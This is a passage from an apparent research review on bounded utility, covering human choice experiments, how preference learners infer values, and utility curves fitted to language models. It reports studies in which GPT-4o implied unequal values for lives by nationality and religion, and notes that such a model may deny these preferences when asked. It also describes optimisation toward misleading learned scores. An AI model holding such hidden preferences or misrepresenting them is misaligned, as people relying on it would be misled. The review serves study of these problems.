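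The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46 per cent of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9 per cent of the consistent ones. By the end of that session, the rate of inconsistent choices had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent. Intransitive choices, in which a student prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent of the possible cases.

One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Some students chose differently at 50 depending on whether they had already turned down the safe investment at 35, and the rate was about 14 per cent at both the beginning and the end. These students seem to have cared about what they had given up for its own sake, which a utility function over retirement income can't represent.

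Reflection did not systematically change the students' estimated aversion to risk. Assuming a constant η for each person, Benjamin and colleagues estimated that a typical student's η was about 0.67 at the start, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.46 to 0.95. It changed little in later rounds of revision or in the second session. The students chose the riskier option slightly more often as they revised. Benjamin and colleagues explain that most students preferred the riskier options throughout but had sometimes chosen the safer ones by mistake, and then corrected those choices. They estimate that the variance of these errors fell by about 70 per cent.

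An η of 0.67 implies no ceiling, but this is weak evidence that the students' utility is unbounded. The researchers chose the sums so that a student with constant η would be indifferent if her η were about 1.6, 3.0 or 4.9, depending on her version. Students with η of 0.7 and 1.3 should therefore make the same choices in every version, and only the assumed pattern of errors distinguishes them. The method's estimates also vary widely between people. In an earlier study that offered older Americans hypothetical gambles, the middle 80 per cent of estimates ranged from 2.5 to 16.

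### Do people accept the rules they break?

Students who revise their choices to be consistent may simply dislike being caught in a contradiction. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, whether they wanted to follow six rules of rational choice, without revealing the gambles to which the rules would apply. For each rule, participants either let it choose for them or chose for themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. They accepted the rules about 85 per cent of the time, but accepted deliberately absurd opposites of the rules, such as preferring C to A after choosing A over B and B over C, only about 10 per cent of the time.

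Participants then chose between gambles with prizes of up to $30, and those who had accepted a rule broke it as often as those who hadn't. When the researchers pointed out that participants' choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases.

Independence is the rule that matters most for bounded utility. It requires that a person who prefers one option to another still prefer it when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third outcome. Allais's two choices test this rule, because the second is the first with an 89 per cent chance of X replaced by an 89 per cent chance of nothing in both options. The test for a ceiling also relies on independence, since without it a person's refusal of a gamble doesn't reveal the average utility of its outcomes.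 Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence further in an online experiment with 500 people.

| Rule that participants accepted and then broke | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence, laboratory | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

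The online participants were as willing to revise their choices between gambles to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence. Fewer people had accepted the opposite (25 per cent, against 75 per cent for independence), and those who did tended to understand the instructions less well. But because participants revised at the same rate for a sensible rule and an absurd one, that rate can't show that the sensible rule reflects people's considered values.

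Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They found good evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two rules: transitivity, and the rule that adding a third option shouldn't reverse a choice between two others. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for added options, though with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not notice when they have broken a more complicated rule, even after someone points it out.

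### Mistakes or reasons?

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design in ways that gave people more reason to keep their original choices. They dropped the absurd rules, which may have made the sensible ones look better by contrast. They let people revisit all their choices, not just those that conflicted with a rule they had accepted. They also showed people what each gamble would pay in the same circumstances.

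In one pair, the first gamble paid €30 with a probability of 20 per cent, €9 with 42 per cent and nothing with 38 per cent. The second had the same chance of paying €30 but paid €9 with 38 per cent and nothing with 42 per cent, so it was worse. But whenever the worse gamble paid €30, the better one paid nothing. In an earlier experiment with the same structure, 42 per cent of people chose the worse gamble, perhaps to avoid the regret of missing the top prize.

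Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up both following and endorsing the rule, and as intentional if she ended up doing neither. About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify this way were intentional. This differs from Nielsen and Rehbeck's result partly because the two studies counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule, while Herweg and colleagues included people who had rejected it from the start. Herweg and colleagues also left out people who endorsed a rule but kept breaking it, and did not test independence. Neither study's percentage is therefore the share of all violations that are mistakes.

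### Which answer should count?

Some researchers think choices made after comparison and reflection are closer to what people really value, because people then have more information and more chances to correct errors. Others worry about demand effects, in which people give the answer they think the experimenter wants. When comparing rescues of different sizes, people may also multiply the numbers instead of asking themselves how much the larger rescue matters to them.

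If reflection brings people closer to their values, the same person should reach similar answers on different occasions. In the retirement study, choices at the start of the two sessions agreed 68.1 per cent of the time, and choices at the end agreed 72.2 per cent. The increase is real but small, and it could also arise if students learned a simple rule for staying consistent.

Demand effects should push people towards whatever rule the experimenter presents. The identical revision rates for independence and its opposite fit that prediction, but people in the retirement study kept more than half of their inconsistent pairs when shown them. Benjamin and colleagues still think their wording may have hinted at an error, because it joined the two conflicting choices with "but". The low revision rate for consistent pairs doesn't rule this out, since those screens gave no such hint.

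Multiplication doesn't explain the donations well. If the business students had simply multiplied what they gave for one doctoral student, their donations would have risen 70-fold rather than six-fold. Comparison also doesn't always make people follow a simple principle. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people discounted a delayed $10 more steeply than a delayed $1,000, and the difference was just as large when they considered both sums together.

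The evidence suggests that people accept simple rules such as transitivity on reflection, but it does not yet show this for independence. Benjamin and colleagues divided independence into simpler steps, and their students corrected most violations of those steps. But Herweg and colleagues report that in other recent experiments, many people kept choices that violated independence after reading arguments against those choices. People may need to see independence in simple steps to understand its appeal, or the steps may hide what they dislike about it.

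Comparing options side by side is also more trustworthy for some judgments than for others. A house buyer will live in her house without the rejected one next door, so a difference that looked large during the viewing may hardly affect her wellbeing. The same could be true of a choice between $20 million and $30 million, so judging each amount separately may better predict experienced utility. But a donor doesn't experience the lives she saves, and the 20th child's life matters no less because the donor never saw a smaller group. If people's valuations stay flat as the number of lives rises, but only when they see each number alone, that is poor evidence that their utility for lives has a ceiling.

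None of these studies showed people a conflict in their own judgments that bears directly on whether their utility is bounded. Suppose someone would rather save a million lives for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of saving a billion, and also says every life counts equally. These views conflict under expected utility, because the gamble saves ten million lives on average. An experimenter could show her the conflict and ask which view she wants to change. If she decided that additional lives matter less after the first million, she would be endorsing diminishing sensitivity, and the experimenter could raise the billion to see whether any number would make her take the gamble. If she still believed every life counts equally and refused the gamble, she would be rejecting expected utility, and her refusal wouldn't show whether her utility is bounded.

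## What should a system that learns human preferences infer?

An experimenter can show someone that two of her views conflict and ask which one she wants to keep. A preference learner, a system that estimates what people value from their choices, ratings or statements, often has only a record of what they chose. If that record contains answers like those in the bird study, where people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, the learner's designers have to decide whether the answers show a limit to people's concern or a failure to express it.

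### Working backwards from choices

A preference learner assumes a rule for how values produce choices, then finds the values that make the observed choices most likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers of language models do this. People compare two answers from a model and pick the better one, and the developers fit a score to each answer using a rule called the Bradley–Terry model. In a common version, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

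P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, call β the rationality parameter. When β is zero, people choose at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the better option. Researchers call people who follow this rule Boltzmann-rational.

The choices determine only the gap between the scores multiplied by β, which measures how reliably people choose the higher-scoring option. If 73 per cent of people choose A, that product is 1, so the gap is 1 if β is 1, and 10 if β is 0.1. Designers usually treat β as the same for every question, which is harmless if people are equally reliable on all of them. But suppose people compare saving 1,000 lives with saving 2,000, then 2,000 with 4,000 and so on. Each doubling adds one unit of value, so value has no ceiling,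 but β starts at 1 and halves each time because the numbers become harder to grasp. A learner that fixes β at 1 will infer gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on. These never add up to more than 2, so the learner will wrongly conclude that value has a ceiling.

### Three readings of the same payments

The payments in the bird study fit at least three accounts of what people value.

| Reading | How the payment arises | Payments for 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds | Value of saving 200,000 birds, compared with 2,000 |
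|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | People pay what the birds are worth to them, which levels off at $88 | $80, $88, $88 | 1.1 times |
| Perception | Every bird matters equally, but the numbers barely register | $80, $84, $88 | 100 times |
| Goodwill | People give about the same to any good cause | $82, $82, $82 | unknown |

The actual averages were $80, $78 and $88, and all three readings' predictions lie within the survey's margins of error. The perception reading assumes that payments grow in proportion to the number of birds raised to the power 0.02. People could respond this weakly because it is hard to judge a number without another to compare it with.

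A learner should update its beliefs with Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each reading by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that reading is true, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the learner starts with a probability of one third for each reading and all three fit the payments equally well, each still has a probability of one third afterwards, and data from another thousand shoppers who answered in the same way would not change that.

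Now suppose people see both programmes side by side and say the larger one is worth at least ten times as much. The likelihoods below are invented. The result is unlikely under the ceiling reading, though people might scale up their answer because they think the experimenter expects it. It is likely under the perception reading, because comparison makes the numbers easier to judge. The goodwill reading implies little about what the birds are worth, so the result is about as likely as not under it.

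| Reading | Before the comparison | Likelihood of the result | Product | After the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.14 |
| Perception | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.233 | 0.50 |
| Goodwill | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.36 |

The learner's conclusion also depends on its starting probabilities. If it had begun with 0.6 for the ceiling reading and 0.2 for each of the others, the same result would change these probabilities to 0.33, 0.39 and 0.28. More results of the same kind would help only if they were independent. If people multiply to please the experimenter in one study, they will probably do so in other studies that use the same wording.

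The figure of 0.50 is also not the probability that value is unbounded. A person who values every bird equally up to a billion birds, and places no value on any beyond that, would give the same answers in both surveys as a person whose value never stops rising. The learner will therefore split the 0.50 between these two possibilities in the same ratio as its prior probabilities for them.

### Can behaviour separate values from mistakes?

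Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. Even if the learner already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, every reward function fits, because some planner turns it into that behaviour. One such planner simply produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. They then apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the learner adopts, it can't rule out a reward function under which that policy's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

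Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. For example, a shopper in the bird study might want nothing and just write down $80, or her only wish might be to do exactly what she does. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation also makes the program only slightly longer. The result is a shopper who wants the birds to die but always acts against her wishes, and she behaves just like one who wants them to live.

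Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that a sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong every bias is, including why anchoring affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They call this claim a conjecture and support it with mostly informal arguments. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) argues that the planner and the reward function together contain more information than the behaviour they produce, so nobody can recover them from behaviour alone. But if the learner knew the planner as well as the behaviour, it could work out what the person wants.

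Critics reply that the argument proves too much, because it would apply to physics as well. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. Someone could always propose a "law" that just lists every event, yet simplicity still seems to guide physicists well. The critics also argue that a complicated explanation can be the simplest one available. If a shopper's behaviour really comes from her values and biases, the shortest program that generates it may be the one that describes them. The absurd explanations would have to include that program and add to it, so they would be slightly longer.

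Defenders of the result answer that physicists mainly want to predict events, while a learner could predict everything a person does and still not know which of her actions were mistakes. Nobody has found a simple way to derive that from her behaviour. Critics also point out that people talk about their mistakes, as when someone says she would exercise more if she were more rational. But talking is behaviour too, so the learner has to assume something about how honest and well informed she is. A reader suggested in a discussion with Armstrong that even a complete model of her brain might not be enough without a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

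The critics have a good case against the conjecture, but the sign reversal remains a problem for any learner that relies on simplicity alone. Mindermann and Armstrong think the solution is to add what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They note that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes. Assuming that people usually try to get what they want would rule out the reading in which the shopper hates birds. It would not help the learner choose between the ceiling, perception and goodwill readings, because in all three the shopper acts sensibly on the information she has.

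Economists face the same difficulty when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) discusses a population whose choices fit two descriptions. In the first, everyone is rational, and half the people place a high value on one good relative to another while the other half place a low value on it. In the second, everyone places the same moderate value on it, but half of them choose irrationally. The two descriptions could justify very different policies, and the choice data can't show which is right.

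### What a wrong model of choice costs

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on learners that assume the wrong rule for how people choose. One theoretical study found that a wrong rule almost always leads to a wrong reward function. Another showed that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the rule can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. This is a worst case, and a small error may often do little harm.

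Experiments can measure how accurate an inference is when researchers know the right answer in advance. In *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025), researchers assigned bidders a cost of 85 units and then tried to infer it from their bids. The estimates were consistently too low when the researchers assumed that people bid perfectly. Allowing for random errors and risk aversion cut the average squared error to about a tenth, but the estimates were still too low.

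*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who compare the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians, where each action can have several outcomes. When the users followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed expected utility chose worse actions than one that assumed prospect theory, and more data did not close the gap. When the users followed expected utility, the learner that assumed prospect theory did worse because it had more parameters to estimate. The prospect theory learner used power functions, which have no upper limit, so it could not infer that a person's values are bounded even if it modeled their attitudes to risk correctly.

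Differences in attention can mislead a learner even when most people choose correctly in every comparison. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with three options worth 2, 1 and 0. In one version, about 60 per cent of people prefer the best option to the middle one, 60 per cent prefer the best to the worst, and 88 per cent prefer the middle to the worst, because that difference is easiest to see. The standard model ranks the middle option first because it wins a larger share of its comparisons.

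Xing distinguishes such comparisons, which are hard because the difference in value is hidden, from those that are hard because the options really are close in value. An even split between two rescues could come from either kind of difficulty. Real data also depart from the standard model. In 15,001 votes between pairs of language models on the website Chatbot Arena, Xing found that no single set of scores could explain the win rates, although the misfit was small. Possible causes include inattention and pooling votes from people who asked different questions.

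### Four ways to do better

The simplest remedy is to assume a known bias is present, then correct for it. Horter and colleagues used a language model to estimate the probability, D, that a bias affected each choice, and then set β = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − D))), where k and θ are tuned constants. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with a 20 per cent probability of bias gets a β of 0.95. A choice with an 80 per cent probability gets 0.05, so the learner almost ignores it. Even when biased choices outnumbered sound ones by three to one in the training data, the models were significantly less likely to favour biased answers.

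That test used questions with a right answer, such as puzzles about probability. Horter and colleagues also include scope insensitivity in a list of biases that can distort people's preferences. A learner that treated scope insensitivity as a bias would discount the bird payments from the start, so it could never learn that someone's concern for birds is limited. It would also need other data to infer what the birds are worth.

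Another remedy is to learn the biases from examples. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a system on behaviour paired with known rewards, and it learned the link between them without a theory of human error. They prove that with enough data this method does as well as any method could, if the behaviour it is later used on comes from the same source as the training data. For money, researchers can create examples by paying people in an experiment. For lives, they would need to know already how much some people truly value 200,000 rescues. They could train the system on small rescues and apply it to large ones, but people may misjudge large numbers differently from small ones.

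Some researchers estimate biases without known rewards by assuming a detailed theory of how people think. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for limited attention and extends the method to driving. The standard approach sometimes failed to capture the behaviour of people with limited attention. But the attention-aware method needs a good theory of attention, and the dispute about large numbers is partly about which theory is right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that such inferences will realistically never be free of all ambiguity and error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

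Better questions can help more than extra data. Xing shows that when attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers a learner needs to tell which option is better. Other measurements can add information that choices leave out. In an experiment where 25 people judged the angles of bars, each choice showed which bar was closer to a target but almost nothing about how much closer. Response times carried some of this information, falling from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Nobody has shown that response times would do the same for judgments about lives.

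The most useful questions are those for which the three readings predict different answers. Researchers could give people a fixed sum that must go to one of two bird charities, so that nobody has to decide how much of their own money to give. One charity would be certain to rescue 2,000 birds, and the other would have a 90 per cent chance of rescuing 200,000. Under the ceiling reading, the sure rescue is worth $80 and the gamble $79.20, so a person who maximizes expected utility would take the sure rescue. Someone who values each bird equally and understands the numbers would take the gamble.

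Finally, researchers can ask people for their considered judgments. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) warns that people may not report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can influence them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites research suggesting that people may form a preference while answering a question. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a 1974 study in which some people changed their minds about the rational answer to Allais's problem after hearing an argument for one side. As with the retirement choices, a revised answer may be an improvement, but it may also depend on which argument the person heard. Treating considered answers as more authoritative than first reactions is a reasonable normative assumption, but designers should state it.

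### An error or a value?

In his 2007 essay *Scope Insensitivity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky treated flat payments as an error. He suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil, and that this image produces the same feeling however many birds are in danger. He advised anyone who wants to do good effectively to rely on the part of the mind that handles numbers. This is persuasive for people who believe that every bird matters. They would be mistaken to treat the rescue of 200,000 birds as only slightly better than the rescue of 2,000, and most would probably want someone to point out the mistake.

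But a flat payment isn't necessarily a mistake. In an online discussion titled *is scope insensitivity really a brain error*, one participant suggests that people might spend a little money to look good to the experimenter, but adds that other examples of scope insensitivity are easy to find and that most people's belief in it doesn't depend on the bird study. A person may also believe that she owes only a fair share to a good cause, or she may have limited concern for wild birds. A system that learns preferences would be wrong to correct any of these people.

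*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues more radically that behaviour comes from learned norms about what suits a situation, and that preferences result from this process rather than cause it. On this view, $80 may just be what people think a decent person would give. The paper also appeals to Occam's razor, claiming that norms explain the same behaviour as utility does with fewer assumptions. The difference is smaller than it seems, because a theory of norms must also specify which norms people have learned and when each applies.

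The better view may depend on the question. When students compared medical treatments side by side, most ranked them by the number of lives saved, so it is reasonable to treat indifference to numbers as an error when someone is judging which rescue is better. But if a learner concluded that she values 200,000 birds at $8,000 and donated that sum on her behalf, it would be ignoring her stated limit on what she will give. If it instead treated her $88 as the value of those birds when advising a government, it might recommend saving 2,000 birds for certain over a 90 per cent chance of saving 200,000, which she may never have intended. The learner can avoid both mistakes by using her payments to predict what she will give and asking her separately how she ranks the outcomes.

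The dispute also doesn't affect every decision. If a government can save either 2,000 or 200,000 birds for the same cost and with the same chance of success, the ceiling and perception readings both favour the larger rescue. They can favour different choices when saving more birds costs more or is less likely to succeed.

### Beyond the numbers people have judged

Within the range of amounts that people have judged, a learner can estimate which options people prefer and roughly by how much, as long as it states its assumptions about mistakes and the format of the questions. Even then, some behaviour reveals only rankings. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what is best for them. If the learner knows only that their mistakes become rare enough over time, it can identify their favourite action in each situation but nothing more about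 their preferences. A stronger assumption, closer to Boltzmann rationality, limits the error in the inferred rewards, but that limit depends on how often people have been in each situation.

The learner's uncertainty should grow beyond the tested range, where nobody has observed people's choices. Suppose people's choices about rescues of up to 1,000 lives imply that value grows as the square root of the number saved. The table shows three ways the curve could continue, with the value of saving 1,000 lives set at 1.

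| Lives saved | Value stops rising | Square root continues | Value rises in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 1 million | 1 | 32 | 500 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

At 2,000 lives, the highest estimate is 1.5 times the lowest, and at a billion it is 500,000 times the lowest. Value could also rise faster than any of these curves, for example if people cared especially about preventing extinction. A learner that fits one formula and reports its margin of error will miss most of this uncertainty, because the margin is calculated as if the formula were right.

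Averaging over the possible curves is better, but it can lead to reckless choices. Suppose the learner gives a probability of 90 per cent to the curve that stops rising, 9 per cent to the square root and 1 per cent to the straight line. The average value of saving a billion lives is then about 5,100, with 98 per cent of it coming from the straight line. The learner would prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a billion lives to saving 1,000 for certain, although it is 90 per cent sure that saving a billion is worth no more than saving 1,000. If it used only the most probable curve, it would give no weight to any lives beyond the first 1,000.

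The average also depends on setting the three curves equal at 1,000 lives. If the learner set them equal at a billion, the curve that stops rising would dominate the average. Choices can't show which scale is right, because multiplying a curve by a positive constant doesn't change the choices it implies.

The danger increases when a system acts on what it has learned, because it will look for the options with the highest scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned score as a mixture of true quality and a misleading feature that people happened to reward. Suppose a system initially chooses equally often between two plans with true quality of 0.8 and 0.5, and only the worse plan has the misleading feature. If true quality makes up 70 per cent of the score, the better plan scores 0.56 and the worse plan 0.65. After fairly strong training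 on these scores, the system will choose the worse plan about 86 per cent of the time, and average true quality will fall from 0.65 to 0.54.

A learned value for lives or money can go wrong in a similar way, because a system that searches for the largest payoffs will look mainly at amounts far beyond the data, where the fitted curve is most likely to be wrong. When a decision depends on how that curve continues, the system should ask people directly, showing them the actual numbers side by side, instead of relying on preferences inferred from much smaller amounts.

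## Do language models trained on human text show the same pattern?

Asking people about very large numbers is slow, and their answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. A language model, a program trained to predict human writing, can answer thousands of such questions quickly and cheaply. If its answers reflected human values, they might show how people would value amounts larger than any they have judged. Researchers have fitted utility curves to language models' choices, and many of these curves flatten as human ones do.

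### Fitting a scale to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models short descriptions of two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and asked which they would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The main experiments used 500 outcomes and 23 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and put the options in both orders, because a model with no preference may always answer "A".

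They turned the answers into utilities with a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and assumes that

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If both spreads are 1, a gap of 1 between the averages means that the model picks the better outcome 76 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 92 per cent.

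The larger models' choices fitted such a scale well. When Mazeika and colleagues sampled three outcomes at a time, the largest models' choices formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

The scale measures how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, which may not match how it would gamble. Mazeika and colleagues checked this with lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. But they averaged the gap between the two across many kinds of outcome, so the result is weak evidence about the shape of the utility curve for lives.

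### Logarithmic curves and exchange rates

To compare different goods, Mazeika and colleagues found the utility of several quantities N of each good, such as lives saved in one country, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b.

"Utility Engineering" reports that a logarithmic curve often fits language models' utilities for different quantities very well, and shows a close fit for GPT-4o's utilities for amounts of wellbeing. If the spread σ of the utilities is the same for every quantity, a logarithmic curve means that the model picks 10 lives over 1 as reliably as it picks 1,000 over 100. This matches Weber's law for comparing numbers.

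The curves also give exchange rates, or how much of one good has the same utility as a given amount of another. GPT-4o's choices implied that about 10 American lives were worth one Japanese life, and 10 Christian lives were worth one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

Because a logarithm grows slowly, a model that barely responds to the number of lives saved can have an extreme exchange rate between two countries even if it chooses one only slightly more often than the other. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same *a*, every spread is 1, and the exchange rate is 10 to 1. If *a* is 1, the model picks the favoured country 95 per cent of the time when the numbers saved are equal. If *a* is 0.1, it picks that country only 56 per cent of the time.

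When *a* differs between goods, the exchange rate also depends on the quantity. If one country's curve is ln N and another's is 0.8 ln N, 10 lives in the first are worth about 18 in the second, and a million are worth about 32 million.

### What the curve assumes about larger numbers

By choosing a logarithmic formula, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that utility has no ceiling, and the close fit does little to support that assumption. The table compares a bounded curve, the isoelastic formula with η = 1.1 applied to the number of lives saved, with the logarithmic curve that best fits the bounded curve's first four values.

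| Lives saved | Bounded curve | Closest logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 1 million | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| 1 trillion | 9.4 | 20.1 |

The bounded curve can never pass 10. Over the first four rows, the average squared difference between the two curves is about 0.04. Mazeika and colleagues removed a good only when this error was above 0.05, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3. The logarithm would therefore pass their check even if the model's utility had a ceiling. The check would also tend to remove goods whose value levelled off sharply, which matter most to whether utility is bounded.

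Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices not used to fit them. Saving more members of the same group almost always had higher utility, but bounded utility can also keep rising with the number saved.

Their published examples involve numbers no larger than 60, so a fitted curve may have to extrapolate far beyond them. For Qwen3.6 Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, saving one cockroach had a utility of −2.49, saving two had −2.13, saving 60 had −1.94 and saving one human had 2.15. A logarithmic curve through the values for 1 and 60 cockroaches reaches the value of one human at about 10^15 cockroaches, while a curve through the values for 2 and 60 reaches it at more than 10^33. If the value of saving cockroaches levels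 off below that of saving one human, no number is enough.

The steepness of the curve also depends on what else is in the list. For MiMo V2.5 Pro, from Xiaomi, each tenfold increase in the number of Muslims saved added at least 1.4 units of utility in a list of people of different religions. In a list of animals that included humans, each tenfold increase in the number of humans saved added about 0.3 units. Zhou and Ackerman fitted each list separately, so the units may differ in size, and neither list shows how much the model values human lives in general.

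### Forced choices and neutral answers

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell suspected that the unequal values came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle every time. When they removed the middle option, the model again favoured some countries over others. They averaged ratings instead of fitting logarithmic curves, so this does not exactly replicate the exchange rates.

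Their result is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4o firmly values some lives ten times as much as others, but it doesn't show that the original preferences were noise. Averaging over both orders of the options cancels any habit of answering "A", so a consistent lean towards Japan must have another cause. The lean could be slight, though, and training may have taught the model to answer "no preference" to questions about nationality.

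Another way to allow for indifference is to add the answers "Equal" and "Depends", as *Mind the Gap* (2026) does for moral dilemmas. It leaves those answers out when it ranks the model's values and reports separately how often they occur. Leaving them out would be a mistake for numbers of lives, because answering "Equal" to a choice between saving a million people and saving two million would suggest a ceiling.

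Mazeika and colleagues ran their own robustness tests by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rewording the question, relabelling the options and placing the question inside long software logs. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions. This supports the ranking of outcomes, but it can't settle the shape of the curve, because the bounded and logarithmic curves in the table above correlate at 0.995 over their first four values.

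Larger changes of wording can have much larger effects. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) gave four OpenAI models several versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save more, and found differences of 69 to 100 percentage points between versions. It argues that no version is a better guide than the others to what a model is disposed to endorse.

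### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

We expect someone who says that saving 1,000 lives is far better than saving one to put more effort into the larger rescue. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models also work harder for outcomes they rank higher. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other models judged the two pieces of writing without knowing what was at stake.

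| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Urging the model to do its best, against not | 77% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" at the task | 61% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 41% |

These figures leave out ties, which were more than half of the results in the first comparison. The 95 per cent interval for that comparison was 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any effect of the preferred outcome was small. A wider gap in utility didn't improve the work either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. The models could do better, since simply asking them for more effort improved their work.

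Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't act as incentives. Another reading is that developers have trained assistants to write equally well whoever benefits. The models did write worse when the outcome was harmful, so consequences can affect the writing, although this may come from training to avoid harm. On either reading, the fitted scale is a poor guide to what a model would give up to save more lives, which is what decision utility is supposed to measure. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models because of the cost.

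### Rating small sums of money

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models to rate from −50 to 50 how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12. They fitted βx^ρ to the ratings for gains, where x is the amount won and ρ is the elasticity of the rating.

When each sum appeared in a separate prompt, the nine models trained as assistants had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37, and the tenth, a base model without that training, had an exponent of about 0.07. At 0.01, a model rates £12 only 4 per cent higher than £0.20. This is as flat as the payments in the bird study, though the fitted functions are still unbounded.

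Marks and Vollberg then gave two of the models more context for comparing the sums. In one condition the model could see its earlier ratings, and in another it rated all the sums in a single list.

| Condition | Exponent for gains, GPT-5 nano | Exponent for gains, Kimi K2.5 | Rating of £12 as a multiple of the rating of £0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sum alone | 0.16 | 0.20 | about 2 |
| Earlier ratings in view | 0.34 | 0.56 | 4 to 10 |
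| All sums together | 0.98 | 0.96 | 51 to 55 |

The same change appeared when the researchers described the amounts as percentage moves in a share price. Asking for ratings in a single list also changes the format of the answer, which might encourage a model to spread its ratings out. But the curve also straightened when the format stayed the same and the model could see its earlier ratings, so comparison itself seems to matter, at least for these two models.

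The straight line is no better a measure of value. Kimi's fitted curve rates £12 at almost exactly 50, the top of the scale, when all the sums appear together. The model seems to have stretched the scale to fit the list, much as the Rotterdam students' ceilings moved with the prizes. If the list had run to £1,200, £12 would probably have scored far lower.

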